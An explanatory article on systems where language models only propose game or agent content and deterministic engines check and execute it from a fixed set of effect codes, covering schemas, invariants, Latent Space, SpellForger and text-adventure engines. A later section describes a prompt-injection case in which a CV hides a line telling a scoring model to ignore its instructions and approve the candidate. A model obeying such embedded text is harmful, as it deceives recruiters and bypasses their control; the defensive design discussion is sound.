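# Language models that propose, engines that execute: limiting generated content to a fixed vocabulary of effects

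## How a fixed vocabulary of effects works

Developers use language models, which are programs that generate text, to invent new content inside running software, such as a spell in a game, a screen in an app, or a repair plan for a failing server. Executing whatever the model writes would expose the software to commands that nobody has reviewed. In some systems, the language model is therefore only a *proposer*, which writes content but cannot execute it. A conventional program, the *engine*, checks each proposal and carries it out by fixed rules, using only operations that its designers wrote in advance.

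In such a system, an *effect* is a change to anything outside the generated content, such as a character's health, a file or a robot's position. An *effect code* is the name of one operation the engine implements, together with its parameters. The *effect vocabulary* is the complete set of codes a proposal may use.

*Web World Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a card game of this kind called AI Spire. When the player wins a fight, Google's Gemini Flash model designs a reward and returns it as a name, a description and some effect codes. For example, a relic might carry the code "start combat strength 1", which makes the engine raise the player's strength by one at the start of each fight. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, ask what the game and the AI each supply in every system they survey. In AI Spire, the game supplies every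 operation, and the model chooses which ones to use, sets the numbers and writes the text.

### From request to effect

The design has four parts. Besides the proposer and the engine there is the *contract*, meaning the machine-checked conditions that a proposal must meet before the engine accepts it, and the *state*, meaning everything the engine keeps track of, such as health, positions and inventories. A small invented game shows how they fit together. Each item in it carries one or two different effects from this vocabulary:

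| Effect code | Permitted values | What the engine does |
|---|---|---|
| damage | 1 to 10 | Lowers the target's health, stopping at zero |
| heal | 1 to 5 | Raises the target's health, stopping at its maximum |
| slow | 1 to 3 | Halves the target's speed for that many turns |
| push | 1 to 2 | Moves the target that many squares, stopping at a wall |

Suppose a player asks for a flask of cold fire that knocks monsters back. The proposer receives the request along with the list of codes, and returns structured data containing the name "Flask of Cold Fire", a sentence of description, and the effects damage 6 and push 1. The data meets the contract, so the engine puts the flask in the player's inventory. When the player throws the flask, the engine looks up damage and subtracts 6 from the monster's health, then looks up push and moves the monster one square. The proposer takes no part in this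 stage. Only the flask's name reflects the cold, because an item can have at most two effects and slow would have been a third.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) formalizes the same arrangement for software agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and databases. The paper's "finite action calculus" has a finite set of action types, a type system for their parameters, a set of policy rules, and a function that allows or denies each action in its context. The model proposes an action, a checker that contains no language model decides whether to allow it, and a trusted adapter translates an allowed action into the real tool call.

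All of this depends on generated content having no other way to cause effects. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) enforces this in the programming language. A program can compute freely, but it can only request an effect, such as sending an invoice, and an interpreter grants or denies the request. Other languages get a similar result with effect types, which state what effects a piece of code may perform, or with capabilities, which are unforgeable values that code must hold to perform them.

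### Three kinds of check

A contract can check a proposal's shape, its meaning, and its fit with the current state of the world. A proposal can pass any one of these checks and fail another.

A *schema* specifies the shape of a piece of data by listing its required fields, their types and their allowed values. AI Spire's schemas require each card to have a whole-number cost and a type of attack, skill or power. In the flask's game, a reply in ordinary prose or an item with no list of effects would fail this check. Some systems enforce the schema while the model is writing through constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would violate the schema.

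Checks on meaning cover types, ranges and references. "Damage 400" has the right shape, a known code followed by a whole number, but it fails because the number is forty times the limit. Many schema languages can express ranges too, so whether a range check counts as a check on shape or on meaning depends on the tool. An item that summons an ice wolf fails if the game has no ice wolf. References matter most where proposals build on earlier content. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring formal arguments in plain English, has the model translate a user's request into a candidate rule. The rule may refer only to declared symbols, and the model must supply a glossary entry for each new symbol.

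Run-time conditions depend on the state at the moment of execution, so inspecting the proposal alone cannot settle them. *State World Models* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a locked chest that an action should open only if the player holds a key, even when the scene looks identical with and without the key. For the flask, the engine has to check at each throw whether the target is within reach.

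In Zhang and colleagues' system for generated video, code applies the rules and decides the outcome before any model depicts it. A language model may then propose dialogue or narration for that outcome. The system validates the proposal against a schema, clamps values into range and allows a limited number of retries. If the retries fail, it uses a default that the rules define. This guarantees that the final output is allowed for the current state and action. Because the set of allowed outputs changes with the state, a schema fixed in advance cannot guarantee this on its own.

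Their tests also suggest how well a model does when it has to apply the rules itself. The benchmark has 50 pairs of cases with the same opening image and action but a different hidden fact, such as who holds the key. Given only the rule, the best of eleven video models produced both correct endings in 32% of pairs. For one of the models, MiniMax-H3, stating the required ending raised the figure from 32% to 64%, and the full system reached 92%. The first increase is the one relevant to applying rules, because the required ending was the only help added. The rest of the gain came with further aids, including a preview clip to guide the layout of the scene.

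Designers also have to decide what happens when a check fails. Clamping keeps the game moving, but it can leave an item's description out of line with its effects, as when a sword that "fells giants" has its damage cut from 400 to 10. Retrying takes time. AI Spire uses stored sample cards when a call to the model fails, which keeps the game playable but makes it less novel.

### Counting the possible items

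The vocabulary in the table is small enough to count. One effect gives 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 20 possible items. Two different effects, applied in an order the engine fixes, give

10×5 + 10×3 + 10×2 + 5×3 + 5×2 + 3×2 = 131.

Names and descriptions can vary without end, but to the engine there are only 151 possible items, and a designer can test them all in an afternoon. If an item can use any combination of the four slots, the total rises to (11×6×4×3) − 1 = 791, which is still testable. Each factor includes one extra value for leaving that effect out, and the subtraction removes the item with no effects.

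There are far more sequences of items than single items, with 22,801 ways to use two in a row and more than 10²¹ ways to use ten. A limit on each use also does not limit the total. Ten uses of a 10-damage item deal 100 damage, even though each use obeys the contract.

AI Alchemy, another game that Feng and colleagues built, had a version of this problem. It simulates falling grains of different materials, and when two materials meet for the first time, a language model proposes the reaction. The simulator restricts the parameters of each reaction, such as how fast a product decays, but reactions can still feed one another. In one chain, life and fire made ash, ash and water made nutrient mud, and mud and life made more life. The designers added an optional AI supervisor that monitors the amount of each element and triggers rain or fire when one is close to taking over. Feng and colleagues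 don't report how often this happens or how well the supervisor works.

### Why safe steps make safe sequences

A short proof can cover all 10²¹ sequences, which testing cannot do. *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines the terms needed. A state machine has a collection of states, an initial state and, for each state, a list of possible transitions to other states. A condition is *preserved* if, whenever it holds in one state, it also holds in every state reachable from there by a single transition. An *invariant* is a condition that holds in every reachable state. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example that a reactor's temperature never passes the threshold for a meltdown.

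The central argument for a fixed vocabulary is an induction. Suppose a condition holds at the start and every effect code preserves it. If the condition holds after *n* steps, it also holds after *n* + 1, because step *n* + 1 applies one of the codes. It therefore holds after any finite sequence of effects.

Suppose a character's health *h* starts between 0 and its maximum *M*. The damage code changes health to the larger of 0 and *h* − *n*, which is between 0 and *h*. The heal code changes it to the smaller of *M* and *h* + *n*, which is between *h* and *M*. Slow and push don't change health. So health stays in range after any number of uses, whether the game has 151 items or 791.

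The proof does not depend on the proposer. A state machine may allow several transitions from the same state, and the proposer and the player only determine which one the engine takes. The conclusion therefore holds whether the model is good, bad or controlled by an attacker. This kind of proof can also rule out an outcome without listing the routes to it. Abel and colleagues use the example of the 8 puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three board and the player has to swap the 7 and the 8. Their proof uses the number of pairs of tiles in the wrong order. A sideways move leaves this number unchanged, and a vertical move changes it by an even number. The starting board has one such pair and the solved board has none, so no sequence of moves solves the puzzle.

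The total-damage problem arises because the damage code does not preserve the condition "this item has dealt at most 50 damage". An item that has dealt 45 damage can hit for 10 more and reach 55. The engine can prevent this by storing the running total in the state and rejecting any hit that would push it past 50. The condition is then an invariant, and the sixth use of a 10-damage item fails.

Designers may have to redefine some codes so that each one preserves the game's invariants. If the total amount of gold must stay constant, for example, separate codes for taking and giving gold each break that rule, while a single "transfer" code preserves it. Adding a code later only requires checking that code against each invariant, but adding an invariant requires checking every code against it.

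### What the proof leaves out

Invariants prevent only the problems that someone thought to specify. In the example game, a player could ruin the game by slowing and pushing the same opponent every turn so that the opponent never gets to act, even though everyone's health stays in range. Bhattarai and Vu's design enforces authorization but not overall safety, since a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email. They respond to the objection that a finite list of actions is too restrictive by noting that deployers can add whatever legitimate actions they need. That is fair, though each addition also creates more permitted ways to do harm.

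Bhattarai and Vu prove that no output from the model can cause a denied action, but their proof applies to the engine as they describe it, and it holds only if the checker is correct and every action passes through it. The guarantee therefore depends on a parser, a policy engine, the adapters and a few other components instead of the language model. If an adapter subtracts health from the wrong character, the guarantee fails for any invariant about who may hurt whom. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for their design, such as no executed violations and fewer than 5% of harmless actions blocked by mistake, but report no results against them.

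The guarantee does not cover text and pictures shown to people. An item's name can be an insult, and its description can say that it heals when its code deals damage. ABDA-NL reduces the risk of such mismatches by showing users the exact formal version of a rule before applying it. Similarly, a game engine could write the rules text from the codes, leaving the model to write only the name and atmospheric details. Video is harder to control. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a clip that contradicts the settled outcome cannot change the state, but the player still sees it. In 8% of test pairs, at least one clip failed to show the ending the rules required.

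The same limits determine how much the design helps against *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction from the user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. David C argues that the problem may never be completely fixed, because language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and advises designers to limit the system's actions through safeguards that involve no language model.

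A fixed vocabulary is such a safeguard. An attacker who fully controls the proposer in the example game can produce, at worst, a well-chosen sequence of legal items. The recruiter's tool would be less protected, because if "approve for interview" is one of its effect codes, the hidden line can trigger an approval without using anything outside the vocabulary.

### A deterministic engine in an unpredictable system

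The engine is deterministic, so the same state and the same effect codes always give the same result. The whole system may still be hard to predict, because the proposer can answer the same request differently each time. For example, a second player who asks for a flask of cold fire might get damage 4 and slow 2.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) bases a general account of this on the rule that the processing may vary as long as the test for accepting its result stays fixed. Before a run, the designers decide which properties of the result matter and what conditions those properties must meet. Two results are equivalent if they agree on the properties that matter. So if names do not matter, a "Frostfire Jar" with damage 6 and push 1 is the same item as the Flask of Cold Fire. The flask with damage 4 and slow 2 is a different item but equally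 acceptable.

Mandl and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has to make a payment service reject invalid IBANs, the international format for bank account numbers. The agent must meet seven conditions and cannot edit the tests that enforce them. One run satisfies all seven. Another uses a software library that is not on the approved list, so the check rejects it even though the code may work. A third run meets every condition with quite different code from the first, and counts as equivalent to it. If nobody specified whether lowercase IBANs are valid, however, two accepted versions could treat them differently without the check detecting it. Mandl and colleagues say that the proposal is conceptual, that the example is an illustration, and that they have not yet evaluated their guidelines.

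Fixing the randomness in a model's sampling can make its output more consistent, but storing the accepted proposal is more dependable. Feng and colleagues turn each location in their worlds into a number that seeds the sampling, so that a planet should look the same on every visit. However, Mandl and colleagues point out that hosted models can give different answers even under settings meant to prevent this, because of small numerical effects and the way servers group requests.

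Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, measured how much such variation remains under constraint. Two fairly small open models each performed two synthetic tasks, calculating loan losses and sorting contract clauses, 100 times under each set of constraints. Without constraints, 42% to 91% of runs matched the most common complete record of steps, depending on the model and task. Fixing the order of steps and allowing one tool at each, along with checks and retries, raised the figure in one of the four model-task combinations, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in the last. The tools and outputs had been nearly identical even without constraints, and the variation was in the wording of the plan that the model wrote beforehand. When Dhage required the plan as schema-checked data, the figures rose to 98–100%. Part of that gain is an artefact, because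 the record now held the validated plan instead of the model's own words. Both tasks also had a single correct procedure, unlike a request for a new spell.

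## Latent Space: spells assembled from a fixed list of components

*Real-Time World Crafting* (Drake and Dong, 2025) describes a playable prototype called Latent Space, which has a larger vocabulary than the invented game with the flask of cold fire. An item in that game can carry at most two effects, while a spell in Latent Space can contain other spells. Players type a request in ordinary English. A language model translates it into JSON, a common text format for structured data, and the engine builds the spell from components that its developers wrote in advance. The JSON follows a *domain-specific language* (DSL), a small language with only the constructs that one purpose needs. Drake and Dong preferred this to general-purpose code, which they consider error-prone and a risk to the game's stability and security.

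The prototype has two modes, each with its own DSL. In Battle Mode, teams take turns casting spells at each other in a two-dimensional artillery game. In Alchemy Mode, players describe new materials and watch them fall, spread and react on a grid.

Developers of older games that accepted typed commands had to either restrict what players could type or prepare a great many responses. *Zork* (1979) rejected any input that did not match its vocabulary. *Façade*, an interactive drama from the early 2000s, accepted free text and mapped it to the closest response its writers had prepared. In Latent Space, players can use any words, and only the engine's vocabulary is fixed. Drake and Dong acknowledge that this still leaves developers with work, since they have to design components that combine well instead of writing every possible spell.

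### From a sentence to a spell

One request in the paper is for "A controllable wind pixie that warps me when I call". The model names the result "Wind scout", sets its count to 1 so that each cast produces one of them, and lists four components:

| Component | Values | Result in the game |
|---|---|---|
| projectile | radius 2, speed 15, gravity 0 | A small object that flies without falling |
| element | wind | The spell's magical element |
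| controllable | mana cost 0.1 | The player can steer the object, for a small price in mana, the resource that pays for magic |
| buttonTrigger | contains teleportCaster | Pressing a button teleports the caster, presumably to the scout |

The engine uses an entity-component-system design. An *entity* is only an identifier for an object in the game. *Components* are pieces of data attached to it, such as a position or an amount of health. All the behavior is in the *systems*, ordinary code that runs over every entity with a particular set of components. For example, a movement system could run on the Wind scout, which has a projectile component, and move it at speed 15. The model switches on existing code by listing a component, but it cannot add a system. Each component is therefore an effect code, and its values are the parameters.

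The prompt documents 19 components in four groups. Eight set a spell's basic form, such as a projectile, a shield or something that crawls along walls, and each spell must have exactly one of these. Four set general properties: element, color, launch angle and mana cost. Three modify movement by making the spell home in on enemies, making it return like a boomerang or letting the player steer it. The last four are triggers, which release a sub-spell after a delay, a button press, an impact or a death. A sub-spell inherits nothing from the spell that contains it, so a fire arrow that bursts into smaller fire arrows needs the fire element at both levels.

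The translation loses part of the request. Nothing in the Wind scout's script makes it a pixie, and only the name hints at one. A different problem is that the model sets the spell's mana cost as well as its powers. A range check can reject a mana cost outside the permitted limits, but it cannot determine whether one within them is fair for that spell.

### Materials, where order matters

The Wind scout's four components make the same spell in any order. A material in Alchemy Mode is a *cellular automaton*, a grid in which each cell repeatedly follows a local rule, and those rules run in sequence.

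For "a cloudy gas that diffuses randomly", the model nests three operations. The outermost picks one of eight directions at random and rotates everything inside it to match. The middle one lets the rule continue only if the neighboring cell in that direction contains air. The innermost swaps the gas with the air. The script names the direction "south", but after the rotation this can mean any of the eight, so the gas spreads out over many turns.

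Order has such large effects because a swap ends the cell's turn. Suppose a player asks for lava that sinks in water and hardens to stone on contact with it. If the hardening rule comes first, the lava turns to stone at the surface. If the sinking rule comes first, the lava swaps with the water below it and its turn ends, so it sinks through the whole lake and hardens only at the bottom. The two scripts contain the same operations and would pass the same checks.

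This second language has 13 operations: three that randomize direction, five conditions and five actions. Each is much smaller than a component such as "homing", and the model has to build every behavior from them. Drake and Dong report that the sandbox produced complex large-scale patterns that its individual rules did not contain. In Battle Mode, new effects came from surprising combinations of abilities that the developers had already written.

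A request for a spell includes a list of the elements currently in the game, while a request for a material includes the full script of every existing material, so that the new one can react with the old ones. If the player asks to change an existing material, the prompt includes an instruction to keep its name, because other materials may refer to it.

### Defaults and the fizzle

After the model replies, a parser removes any text around the JSON. A validator then checks that the JSON is well formed, that every component type exists and that the parameters are within range. If a parameter is missing, the engine fills in a default. If the script can't be repaired, the spell produces a harmless "fizzle", so the player sees that it failed and the game doesn't crash.

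Defaults have a similar drawback to clamping. If the model left out the Wind scout's gravity and the default were ordinary gravity, the scout would drop to the ground. The player would get a legal spell that behaves wrongly, with no sign that the engine had changed anything. A fizzle is at least an obvious failure, though it doesn't show what went wrong.

The validator may also accept scripts that break the language's own rules. One rule forbids giving a death trigger to a "manifestation", one of the eight basic forms. Drake and Dong's grading instructions give a middling score to scripts that are valid JSON but contain this kind of conflict. Such scripts would not need their own grade if the validator rejected them all.

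### How large one spell can grow

Drake and Dong don't state a maximum for a spell's count or nesting depth. They prompt the model to use a count only when "strictly appropriate" and to keep numbers sensible for a game, but it may not comply. The validator's range check may well include a limit on count, since the paper's version of the prompt omits most of the ranges.

If each trigger fires once, nesting alone cannot release more sub-spells than the model writes out. Each trigger contains the full text of its sub-spell, and the published format gives a spell no way to refer to itself. The length of the model's reply therefore limits the total.

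Counts are more dangerous because they multiply. With a count of 1,000, the same script would create 1,000 spells with 20 sub-spells each, or 21,000 objects in total. The prompt offers a count only for the outermost spell. If sub-spells could have counts too, a script of a few lines with three nested levels of 100 would put a million projectiles on the screen.

Such a spell could freeze the game or deal enough total damage to ruin a match without violating any condition on health or position. Guaranteeing that every script finishes, as the game Dungeon Crawl Infinite does for its typed scripts, would not be enough by itself, because a script that creates a million projectiles can still finish.

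As with an item's total damage, the engine can keep a running count of active objects and block any new one that would exceed a fixed limit. Alchemy Mode would need a similar limit on how far a material can spread, because a material that turns every neighboring cell into a copy of itself could fill the grid.

The paper reports no adversarial test. Its automated experiments used only "good faith" inputs, and Drake and Dong say a production version would need stronger protection than the fizzle against hostile or nonsensical requests. A hostile player is still limited to legal spells, but it is unknown how badly those spells could disrupt a match.

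### What the validity figures measure

For their main experiment, Drake and Dong had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 100 creative requests. They gave these to four models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 4B, a small model used as a baseline. They tested each model with no worked examples, one example and several, both answering directly and using *chain-of-thought* prompting, which here meant first writing a plan that matched the player's phrases to components. The 24 combinations of model and prompt gave 2,400 scripts. They used another 200 scripts, for 2,600 in all, to test the grading and to measure how much of a description is preserved in translation.

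Nearly all the spells were valid. The lowest figure for any combination was 96%, and with 50 scripts behind each percentage, only 4 of the 1,200 spells failed. Materials were harder:

| Prompt | Gemma 3 4B | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 92% | 90% | 82% | 100% |
| No example, with plan | 76% | 88% | 92% | 100% |
| One example | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
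| One example, with plan | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Several examples | 100% | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Several examples, with plan | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

These percentages correspond to 48 invalid scripts out of 1,200, 40 of them from prompts without an example. One example brought every model to at least 98%. Claude 4 Sonnet needed no examples to write valid scripts, so the paper's abstract is too strong, as far as validity goes, in calling several examples necessary for the more complex scripts. Planning first helped Gemini 2.5 Flash but made Gemma considerably worse when there was no example to follow.

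All of these figures describe scripts after repair. Drake and Dong say the error handling salvaged most flawed outputs, but they do not report how many scripts needed it. A score of 100% could therefore include many replies with missing values or stray text. The figures show how often a player would get some working spell, which matters for a game, but they overstate how well the models wrote the language. They also don't measure whether the spell matched the request, since a plain projectile is valid no matter what the player asked for.

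### How much of the request survives

To judge the match, Drake and Dong had another model, GPT-4.1, rate every valid script from 1 to 5 on four scales. *Creative alignment* is how well the script captures the theme of the request, and *instruction following* is how well it obeys specific commands. *Emergence* is higher when the script makes welcome additions that the player did not ask for. *Structural coherence* is how well the script follows the rules of the language that basic validation does not check.

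They first tested this judge on 80 scripts, half of them good scripts written by experts and half damaged versions with components replaced at random or removed. For spells, the judge ranked a good script above a bad one roughly 82% to 92% of the time, depending on the scale. For materials, the range was 70% to 96%, lowest for structural coherence. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also agreed poorly with the first on the structural coherence of materials (a rank correlation of 0.36, against 0.76 or more on the other three scales). The test is reasonable, but random damage is probably easier to spot than a plausible misreading of a player's request. GPT-4.1 may also favor GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the same family, a bias that Drake and Dong acknowledge.

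The choice of model mattered most, explaining about 12% of the variation in creative alignment for spells and 35% for materials. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on spells, and Gemma scored well below the larger models on both tasks. Examples did not clearly change the ratings of spells but improved every rating of materials. Creative alignment and emergence were higher in both languages when the model planned first, though planning explained only about 1% of the variation.

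Some descriptions were based on an existing script, so the components could certainly express them. The scripts that models wrote from these descriptions scored about one standard deviation higher on creative alignment and instruction following than scripts written from the free creative requests. The gap is only a rough measure of how much the fixed vocabulary limits the results, because the two sets of requests also differed in other ways, but it is what one would expect if players often ask for things that the components cannot provide.

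These descriptions came from a round-trip test. Drake and Dong generated 30 random spells and had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each one in four ways: as a story or in technical language, and briefly or in detail. A model then tried to rebuild the spell from the description alone. Drake and Dong compared the original and rebuilt scripts by the share of component names they had in common, and by *tree edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and changes needed to turn one script's structure into the other's.

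Technical descriptions preserved more than stories did, especially when they were detailed. Detailed technical descriptions needed about 7.4 fewer edits than detailed stories, and the overlap in component names was 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Among brief descriptions, the technical ones needed only about 1.8 fewer edits. Brief stories needed less than one edit more than detailed stories by Drake and Dong's own estimates, although they single out the brief story as especially harmful. Spells with deeper nesting were also harder to rebuild, so more is lost in the most expressive part of the language.

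The result is awkward for a game, because few players want to write a specification to get a spell. Real players may also get worse results than those in the test, where every description began from something the language could express. A misreading may do little harm when the aim is entertainment. In a pilot study with six players, some enjoyed results that had little to do with their request. The six players gave median ratings of 4 for creative alignment, 4 for instruction following and 3 for emergence. Their ratings correlated weakly with the judge's for creative alignment (0.37) and instruction following (0.34), and not significantly for emergence. Some players also found it hard to work out what the system could do, a problem that the player studies of Pharos Night and IF:CARGO examine more closely.

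Speed also varied, from an average of 3.35 seconds for Gemma to 12.2 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Storing finished spells would avoid repeating the wait. The survey *AI Native Games* (2026) gives the example of *Infinite Craft*, which caches the result of each combination of concepts so that it stays the same in later play.

### Letting the model write code

Latent Space cannot make a spell whose behavior no component implements. A system called GROMIT removes that limit by having a language model write new code for the Unity game engine during play. According to the project's web page, *Opportunities and Challenges for Runtime Behavior Generation in Games*, a player's action triggers the generation, and GROMIT compiles the code and adds it to the running game without a developer's involvement. The project has three demonstrations: a sandbox where players change the surroundings by command,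 an escape room where the model invents what happens when two objects meet, and an adventure game where it combines existing spells into new ones.

A compiler checks that code is well formed and that its types agree, but not that a new spell is fair or that it doesn't alter the player's saved progress. No general method can even determine, for every possible program, whether it will finish. In Latent Space, a developer can read the code behind all 19 components before release, while GROMIT generates code only when a player triggers it.

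Open code also worked less reliably. GROMIT produced the requested behavior in up to 85% of cases when the developers had designed the game with it in mind. Kim's (2024) summary of the research titled *What's the Game, then?* gives 85% for a scene called Blockland and 30% for one called Traffic, with GPT-4 writing the code and the system recompiling after errors. The gap suggests that a model with a full programming language still depends on developers to prepare functions for it to use. These percentages are not comparable with the validity figures for Latent Space, which count any legal script as a success.

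The GROMIT paper also reports interviews with 13 game developers, who were interested but worried about quality, the expectations of player communities and how such a tool would fit into their work. The paper lists guardrails for generated behavior as future work. Luo and colleagues point out that this evidence concerns the generation of behavior and its place in development, not how players respond.

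Models have improved a great deal since then. Luo and colleagues cite an Anthropic engineer's report that Claude Fable 5.2 produced the first version of *Saltline*, a browser-based first-person shooter, from one prompt in about eight hours without human feedback. Failed compilation is therefore a weaker reason to avoid open code than it was in 2024. The remaining reason is control, because a model that writes excellent code can still write something the developers would not have allowed.

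### Filling in a template

Other designers give the model less freedom than Latent Space does. *SpellForger* (Silva, Salum and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which every spell is defined by the same fixed set of properties. The game uses BERT, a language model that processes text but does not generate it, trained to turn a player's description into numbers. One number selects the type of spell: projectile, fireball, thunder, trap or area effect. Others set its power, speed, area and color.

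The rest of the template is a four-by-four grid. Its rows are events, such as hitting an enemy or an ally, and its columns are health, speed, defense and mana. Each square contains −1, 0 or 1, meaning a harmful effect, no effect or a helpful effect. For example, a −1 where "hits an enemy" meets "health" makes the spell damage enemies over time. The grid has 3¹⁶ possible settings, and the five types of spell bring the total to about 215 million combinations. No description can produce a spell inside a spell, because the template has no place for one.

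The designers also control the numbers. They write a list of values for each property, and the model's output only selects a position along that list. Positions start at zero and can fall between values, so if the list for power is 10, 20, 50, an output of 1.5 means 35, halfway between the second and third values. Power can never exceed 50, and the designers can rebalance the game by editing the list.

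SpellForger also sets mana costs differently from Latent Space. The engine calculates the cost from the spell's type, numerical values and effects, so the model cannot assign a low cost to a powerful spell. Some drawbacks, such as damage to the caster, reduce the cost. If the designers also reduced it for harming allies, a player without allies could get the reduction without ever suffering the drawback.

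The fixed template makes the game fast, at about 200 milliseconds per spell on the player's own computer. It also makes the vocabulary harder to extend. In Latent Space, developers who add a component write its code and describe it in the prompt. Silva and colleagues had to produce training examples for every feature, which they found challenging as they kept adding features during development. They report no test of how well the spells match players' descriptions.

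Roblox, an online platform for building and playing games, applies a template to three-dimensional objects. The generator produces shapes instead of text, but the division of work is similar. Roblox (2026) launched the feature in beta with two schemas. "Body-1" covers any object made of a single piece. "Car-5" requires five pieces with fixed names: a body and four wheels, with each wheel named by its position.

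The names connect the shape to its behavior. In the example in Roblox's developer guide *Model generation*, a program requests a "green dragon car with 4 wheels" under the car schema. It then looks up each wheel by name and attaches a driving script that Roblox wrote in advance and that adjusts to the car's size and shape. The player can request a car that looks like a dragon, but it won't fly because the driving script has no code for flight. Developers can also set a maximum number of triangles for each object. Drake and Dong do not specify a size limit of this kind for spells.

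| System | What the model supplies | What the software can check or fix in advance | What the model cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GROMIT | Program code | That the code compiles | Very little, within what Unity code can do |
| Latent Space | Components, their values and nested spells | Syntax, component types and ranges | Behavior that no component implements |
| SpellForger | A type, four properties and a grid of effects | Every possible value, and the formula for cost | Nested spells and any effect outside the grid |
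| Roblox, car schema | Five shapes | The number of parts and their names | Any behavior |

During early access, players generated more than 160,000 objects with the Roblox feature, many of them in *Wish Master*, a game in which players wish for things and see them appear. Its developer told Roblox that players who used the feature spent 64% more time in the game on average. The feature may not have caused the difference, since the most enthusiastic players may also have been the most likely to try it. The developer also said that players asked for things that didn't exist or phrased their wishes in ways the team had not expected.

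Roblox has since made the list of parts open-ended. *CubePart* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that lets a developer name any parts and produces one shape for each name. Roblox's announcement, also titled *CubePart* (2026), gives the example of a race car with a gun, headlights and an exhaust pipe. It calls the list of parts a contract between the object and the game's code. The gun does nothing until a developer writes a script that fires it. The part names are more reliable than the geometry, because parts sometimes overlap and the model still confuses positions such as front left and rear right. A wheel can therefore have the correct name but be in the wrong place, which makes the steering script turn the wrong wheel.

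## Text adventures: free player input turned into recorded changes of state

In a text adventure, the player reads a description of a place and types what to do next. The game then has to work out the new state of the fictional world from its current state and the actions the player wants to perform. *PAYADOR* (2025) calls this the *world-update problem*. For *Zork* and other early parser games, programmers wrote a separate update for each action the game accepted.

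A language model can interpret almost any phrasing, but the engine may still have no operation for what the player wants. In Latent Space, spells it can't build fizzle harmlessly. *CriticaLLM* (2026) describes a judge model that compares the player's text with the rules, the story and the current state, and explains any rejection. Two other systems try to carry out the unexpected request instead. One reduces every action to a few general kinds of change, and the other writes a new action while the game is running.

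### Three kinds of change for any action

Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues (2026), in *World-State Transformations for Neuro-symbolic Interactive Storytelling*, place no limit on what players can type, only on what can change as a result. Each permitted change is a *transformation*, a routine that programmers write in advance along with its consistency checks. There are three:

- An item moves between the player and the current location, or between the player and another character.
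- A blocked location becomes reachable.
- The player moves to a new location.

In one recorded game, the player is in a garden with an apple in the inventory and a toy car in view. The player types "I take the toy car". The model receives this sentence and a text version of the state, and returns one change: the toy car is now in the inventory. It writes "None" for passages and the player's location, and adds a message saying the player has picked up the car. The engine then moves the car from the garden to the inventory. When the player walks to a cabin on the next turn, the description mentions both the apple and the car because the engine has recorded them.

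The system would have recorded the same change whether the player had grabbed the car, pocketed it or hooked it with a stick. This makes the system more flexible than one would expect from its three transformations. For example, one tester entered a locked garden through a window that the designers had mentioned only as description.

The engine doesn't record anything outside the three transformations. If the player paints the purple car green, the car stays purple in the state, even if it is green in the message. Conversations are lost too, because the system resets the model's prompt every turn and keeps only the structured state.

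### What went wrong in the tests

Eight people each played two scenarios, half of them in English and half in Spanish. Half played with Gemini 1.5 Flash and half with Llama 3 70B. In one scenario, a girl has to fetch her turtle from the locked garden and take it to the kitchen. In the other, a gaucho with magical powers has to put out a wall of fire and solve a riddle to reach a prisoner. All eight players finished both. Góngora and colleagues examined every turn and counted these errors:

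| Source of the error | Turtle | Prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Model: moving items | 15 | 1 |
| Model: moving the player | 2 | 5 |
| Model: unblocking locations | 1 | 6 |
| Engine: order of changes | 7 | 0 |
| Engine: details it had not stored | 1 | 0 |

Gemini made 13 of the 30 model errors and Llama made 17. With four players per model, that difference is too small to rank them. Góngora and colleagues don't give the total number of turns, so the error rates are unknown.

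All 15 item errors in the turtle scenario came from a nickname. The state includes the girl's name for her turtle, "Hojita", so players used it and the model sometimes copied it into its proposal. The engine had no object called Hojita, so it rejected the move. A list of aliases for each object would probably have prevented these errors.

The ordering errors occurred because the engine always moves items first, then unblocks locations, then moves the player. When a player typed that they were going to the kitchen to put the turtle down, the engine should have moved the player before the turtle.

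Two players answered the riddle wrongly and the model unblocked the cell anyway, even though its prompt contained the right answer. The engine accepted the change because unblocking a blocked cell is a legal transformation. The engine stores the answer to each puzzle, so it could check the player's answer itself, with some tolerance for wording. But a similarly strict check on the garden, requiring the key or the hammer, would have ruled out unplanned solutions such as the window one player used.

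### Writing a new action during play

*STORY2GAME* (Zhou, Basavatia and colleagues, 2025) lets the list of actions grow. It uses GPT-4o-mini to write a story and then build a text game in which the player can act it out. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before it can run, and *effects*, the changes it makes. If a player tries an action the game lacks, the model writes one in the same format.

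One of their examples is "distract the guard":

1. The model returns structured data for the action. The player and the guard must both be in the dungeon, and the player must already have set a bush on fire. The effect sets the guard's "distracted" attribute to true, and the message is "You distracted the guard."
2. The engine adds whatever the action needs and the game lacks. Here it gives the guard a "distracted" attribute, with a starting value that the model chooses. If no action exists for burning the bush, the system generates that as well, but it goes only one level deep so that the chain of requirements ends. For other actions it may have to create an item, such as a torch, which it places in a random room.
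3. The model reviews the existing actions that involve the guard and decides whether the new attribute affects them. An action for sneaking past the guard, for example, might now require a distracted guard.
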